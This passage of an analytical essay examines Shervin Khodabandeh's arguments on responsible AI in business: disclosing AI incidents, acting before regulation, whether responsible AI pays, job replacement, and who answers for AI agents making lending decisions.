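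People should trust a system less if they learn that it fails more often than its maker implied, so lower trust isn't always a bad result. Khodabandeh's better argument is that companies need to learn quickly from each other's failures, which holds even if admitting those failures hurts the companies that do it.

I doubt that admitting mistakes would reduce polarisation much. Some critics object mainly to errors and secrecy, and candour might win them over. But Mahmoudi objected even to error-free facial recognition, and admitting past errors can't settle that disagreement.

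### Reporting incidents together

In her interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Finlay proposed making disclosure a shared habit. Partnership on AI had worked with researchers on a system for reporting incidents, probably the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources that Allmendinger and colleagues used. The partnership had also published guidance identifying 22 points at which developers should disclose and deal with risks, from early research to monitoring after release. Finlay said companies felt alone in weighing AI's risks against its benefits, and she wanted them to know that others were struggling with the same questions.

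This eases the problem of being the first company to disclose a mistake. A database can record a failure whether or not the company admits it, and companies that follow the same guidance stand out less when they disclose. But Ransbotham said the organisations that join such efforts are probably inclined to behave well anyway. Finlay replied that the partnership's work shouldn't hinder regulation.

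Compulsory disclosure has had encouraging results. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them, according to a study cited by Saeri and colleagues. Both rules also applied to competitors, so no company had to disclose before its rivals did.

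Two American states have passed laws on AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Saeri and colleagues note that these reports aren't public. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law requires a bank or retailer that only deploys AI to report anything.

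*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would define which AI incidents listed companies must disclose, drawing on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks. The paper's examples include "errors requiring widespread customer remediation", which seems to cover several hundred wrongly refused loans. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and several hundred loans might be too few to matter to a large bank's investors.

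## Responsibility, regulation and business value

Most companies that deploy AI can still decide how much to spend on preventing harm. Khodabandeh wants them to start that work before the law requires it. He has also argued at length about how companies make money from AI, but that argument is largely separate.

### Acting before regulation

After the 2021 interview with Elizabeth Renieris, Ransbotham called her advice "a very managerial thing". Khodabandeh agreed and said that responsible AI was about "allocation of resources to solve a problem". He added that only some organisations allocate those resources, and that one that cares doesn't have to "wait for all the regulation to settle down". For the bank in the earlier examples, this would mean paying for checks on its approval rates before any law required them.

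He closed the discussion by saying that "nothing is really stopping us" from talking about ethics and making changes. But in MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript of the interview itself, he says many organisations lack the infrastructure, investment or incentives even to have the conversation.

The two remarks are compatible if "stopping" means forbidding. No law forbids a bank from testing its program for bias. But suppose the head of lending earns a bonus based on the number of loans, and a proper test would delay a new program by a month. She is free to run the test but would lose money by doing so. Her chief executive could change the bonus. Khodabandeh was probably thinking of people at that level, since he mentioned "very senior people and powerful people" who care. But Renieris had already said that companies are "beholden to quarterly reports and shareholders", so the chief executive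 has a similar problem.

For their 2022 report, Renieris and colleagues asked 1,093 executives about responsible AI. Of these, 84% considered it a matter for top management, but only 25% had a full programme. So at least 59%, or roughly 645 executives, held that view but worked somewhere without a full programme. It's easy to call something important in a survey, so some of them may not care much, but others probably do, which suggests that caring isn't enough.

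Renieris agreed with Khodabandeh that companies shouldn't wait. She said so much material was available that ignoring the subject felt almost reckless. But she said that "education is not a substitute for regulation", and she favoured laws about process. In her view, companies have no incentive to audit their algorithms and publish the results, but most would probably do so if a law required it. She also suggested looking at directors' expertise, and at share structures that leave one or two people in control of a company. Khodabandeh didn't dispute any of this, and he mentioned regulation alongside education and incentives when he took up the comparison with food, so he isn't against regulation.

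Union Bank of the Philippines has done roughly what he recommends. It set up a working group to debate its AI models, although the country didn't yet require such governance. David Hardoon, who ran the Aboitiz conglomerate's data and AI company, described the group in MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's *Regulating AI Innovation* (2023). Its members come from risk, legal, compliance, marketing and customer service. They discuss models that have already passed their statistical tests, because a model that goes wrong even 5% or 10% of the time can harm customers or the bank's reputation. Hardoon had previously worked for Singapore's financial regulator, though, and seemed to expect a requirement in the Philippines too. Expecting a law would give the bank a reason to prepare that other companies may not have.

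In 2024, after the interview with Rebecca Finlay, Khodabandeh compared using AI with driving. In MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript, he says that it doesn't matter whether a police officer is following, and that people have accepted that a reckless driver will "endanger your own life, other people's lives". He thought the way culture and technology meet would be key, "rather than just a bunch of regulations" and technical fixes.

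Most people drive fairly carefully on an empty road, but rules helped to form the habits that Khodabandeh describes as "ingrained in us". Drivers have to pass a test to get a licence, they pay more for insurance after a crash, and the people they injure can sue them. They also have a reason for care that a bank lacks, which is that they could be killed, as he said himself. When a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears most of the loss and the bank may never find out. A haulage company would be a better comparison, because its managers set the schedules but aren't in the lorry when a tired driver falls asleep. That is one reason American and European laws limit drivers' hours.

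The European Union has meanwhile given companies more time to act on their own. Its AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including programs that assess people's creditworthiness. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A bank that was waiting for the law can now wait another sixteen months while its program continues to refuse people credit, which is a good argument for Khodabandeh's advice. The delay will also test that advice, because a bank that now cuts its responsible AI budget was probably spending the money only because of the law.

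### Compliance, duty or advantage

People who want companies to use AI responsibly can mean quite different things by "responsible AI". If it is only compliance, a company only has to follow the law. If it is a duty, a company should practice it whether or not it is profitable. If it is a competitive advantage, even a company that cares only about profit should want it.

It matters which of these is right when responsibility costs money. In the earlier lending example, the bank had to make about 80 bad loans to find out whether it was treating southerners unfairly, and the fairer program then brought in no more repayments than the old one. If no law had required the experiment and no customer would ever have heard of it, a bank interested only in compliance or advantage would have skipped it, but one that recognised a duty might have gone ahead.

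Khodabandeh thinks compliance is not enough. Most of his remarks fit the idea that responsible AI is a duty, including the driving comparison and his 2021 statement that "we already have the right values". In the Finlay interview, he spoke of the need to be ethical and make sure AI does no harm, but he described this as "more like protecting" and went on to ask how AI could create new jobs. It was Finlay who connected the two, replying that companies need to work safely and responsibly to innovate and open up new markets.

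Hardoon had made a similar claim the year before. He "vehemently" opposed the view that governance stifles innovation, and said governance would produce "more and even better innovation". Khodabandeh's reply seems to have been about the value of dialogue between people and AI, although the transcript does not name the speakers. A listener could still easily assume that the hosts shared Hardoon's view.

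The articles and reports Khodabandeh has co-written link competitive advantage to the use of AI agents rather than to responsibility. Candelon and colleagues, writing in Fortune (2025), argue that the way companies redesign themselves around AI agents will determine whether AI becomes "a new basis for strategic differentiation". The online shop listing for the report by Ransbotham and colleagues describes it as a study of how organisations that adopt agentic AI "are gaining advantage". A company could adopt agents and redesign itself around them while still treating its customers badly. Khodabandeh comes closest to claiming that responsibility pays when he predicts that admitting mistakes would raise public trust, but he doesn't mention profit there.

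### Why people matter to profit

The 10/20/70 rule, which assigns 70% to people and ways of working, summarises Khodabandeh's argument about business value. When he mentioned it in MIT Sloan Management Review's bonus episode, he didn't say what the three figures are percentages of. If they are shares of a budget, a bank with $1 million for a new lending program should set aside $700,000 for work such as training loan officers and rewriting procedures. If they describe difficulty instead, the bank learns that the human part is hard but not how much to spend on it.

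BCG sells help with the 70%, so supporting evidence from outside the firm is useful. Hardoon estimated that about eight times out of ten when his bank's working group debated a model, the solution was something other than data or AI, often a change in process. According to Fortune (2026), a 2025 study from MIT attributed most failures of AI projects to causes such as poor integration into people's work and too much reliance on generic tools, not to the models themselves. Both suggest that the human part is large, but neither is precise enough to show whether it is 70% or 50%.

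Khodabandeh made the fuller case in his 2022 TED talk, which is outlined in an automated summary, Glasp's *Why People and AI Make Good Business Partners* (2025). Only about 10% of companies get any meaningful financial impact from their investments in AI, and they differ from the rest in how their people and AI work together. People have the final say on the AI's suggestions and learn from them, while the AI learns from people's decisions. At the health insurer Humana, for example, AI recommendations improved pharmacists' conversations with patients, and customer satisfaction scores rose. Khodabandeh said companies that manage this well get five times as much financial value.

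The 10% probably comes from *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning*, a 2020 report in the joint series by BCG and the magazine, which Khodabandeh co-wrote. The report relied on a survey of managers, so it used their estimates of what AI had earned instead of company accounts. The fivefold difference is also hard to interpret, because companies that can afford to retrain their staff may have been more profitable or better run before they bought any AI.

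The MIT study found that only about 5% of AI pilots were delivering measurable value. This doesn't necessarily mean that things have got worse since the talk, because the study counted pilots rather than companies. If a hundred companies each ran twenty pilots and one succeeded at each, every company would have a successful pilot even though only 5% of pilots succeeded.

Learning from people isn't always good, either. In the lending example, the bank's program learned the loan officers' bias, and a feedback loop would have made it better at imitating them.

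### Ten employees and a spare 30%

Khodabandeh told Finlay that AI would replace tasks but not entire workers. An executive who expects a 12% rise in productivity may plan to employ 12% fewer people, and he thought this was valid reasoning only for someone who hadn't seen the alternatives. He imagined an employee saying that "30% of my tasks have been replaced", and pointed out that "you can't fire 30% of me". A company that looked beyond costs could add up everybody's 30% and use the time for new products and growth.

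Suppose ten employees each work 40 hours a week and earn $60,000 a year. AI takes over 30% of their tasks, which frees 12 hours a week for each of them and 120 hours for the team. The remaining 280 hours are full-time work for seven people, so the company can dismiss three and save $180,000 a year in wages. It couldn't do this with a single employee, who would still be needed for 28 hours a week.

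If the company keeps all ten people, it has 6,000 spare hours a year. Using them on new work is more profitable than dismissing three people only if that work earns more than $30 an hour before wages. The company should also consider factors such as severance pay and the loss of people who know the customers. A lender with a long queue of applicants could easily find such work, but one with no more customers to serve might not, and its managers wouldn't necessarily be short-sighted to cut jobs.

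The reasoning in Khodabandeh's joke holds for one employee, or for ten whose jobs are too different to combine. For a team doing similar work, it also requires enough profitable new work, which is plausible in a growing company. The argument gets weaker as AI takes over more tasks. If AI did 90% of them, one person could do what was left of all ten jobs, and the company would have to find new work for the other nine.

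Khodabandeh has noticed that the division of labour between people and AI is changing. In the first episode of the eleventh season of MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast, he said that the split had been clear ten years earlier, when AI found patterns in huge amounts of data while people negotiated, thought creatively and showed empathy. He called the change since then "a double-edged sword".

### Does responsible AI pay?

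Even if Khodabandeh is right about jobs and learning, it doesn't follow that responsible AI is profitable. For that to follow, keeping employees and giving them the final say would have to count as responsible AI, or at least lead to it, and the same habits would have to protect outsiders such as loan applicants. The company's gains would also have to exceed what it spent on audits and delays and what it lost by giving up profitable but harmful uses.

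The argument is doubtful where it moves from employees to outsiders. Loan officers and a program could learn from each other how to recognise borrowers who will accept an excessive interest rate without complaining. They would learn quickly, nobody would lose a job and the bank would make more money, but the borrowers would be worse off.

BCG, which sells responsible AI programmes, goes further than Khodabandeh by connecting such programmes with business benefits in its joint research with the magazine. In the 2023 report on responsible AI, organisations whose chief executive was hands-on in the subject reported 58% more business benefits than those with a less involved chief executive.

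The 58% is a difference in the number of benefits organisations named, not a rise in profit. If organisations with a distant chief executive named two benefits on average, the others would have named about three. The survey also doesn't show whether the chief executives caused the difference, or whether responsible AI is profitable. A profitable company may have more time for responsible AI, and a well-run company may do well at both. The same person answered both questions, and someone who admires the chief executive is likely to give generous answers to each.

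More recent support is mostly opinion. Jeffrey Saviano, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school who spent three decades at the accounting and consulting firm EY, told MIT Sloan that rushing can undermine a company's ability to launch a responsible AI programme that delivers measurable business value. He may well be right, but the claim still needs to be tested. A good study would follow companies' accounts before and after they started such programmes and compare them with similar companies that started later.

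### Who answers for an AI agent?

Khodabandeh dealt more directly with responsibility in a 2025 report on agents, written with Ransbotham and other colleagues. They argue that companies must treat agents as workers to get the full benefit from them, and that governance must be mandatory. Since the advice is for managers, they presumably mean that a company's leaders should insist on governance. They also say that agents affect who has the right to decide what, and "the culture of accountability", so companies can no longer leave technology to one group of executives and strategy to another.

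According to BCG, 35% of companies surveyed for the report were already exploring agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon, but few had worked out how to manage it. MIT Sloan adds that many are deploying agents without fully addressing governance and accountability. Four years after Khodabandeh said that nothing was really stopping them, many companies were still putting the technology first.

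Thinking of agents as workers could make this better or worse. In the same survey, 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a co-worker than a tool, according to UNLEASH's *76% of executives view agentic AI as a co-worker* (2025). Ransbotham told Hardoon in 2023 that about 60% of people in the previous year's research thought of AI as a co-worker, but most companies hadn't heard of agents then. Unlike a human worker who wrongly refuses a loan, an agent can't explain itself, lose a job or end up in court, and it can't pay damages. A manager who blames the agent is therefore, in effect, holding nobody responsible.

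The comparison is more useful if it reminds the company of its duties as an employer. Courts generally hold employers liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, and a bank could accept the same responsibility for its agents. It would then have to decide which manager answers for each agent. That manager can't check every decision. If an agent decides 2,000 loan applications a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, the bank would need about 21 people working eight hours a day. It would be more practical for the manager to set the agent's limits, check a random sample of its decisions and have the power to switch it off. If the head of lending gets this job and her bonus still depends on the number of loans, she will have a financial reason not to switch the agent off.
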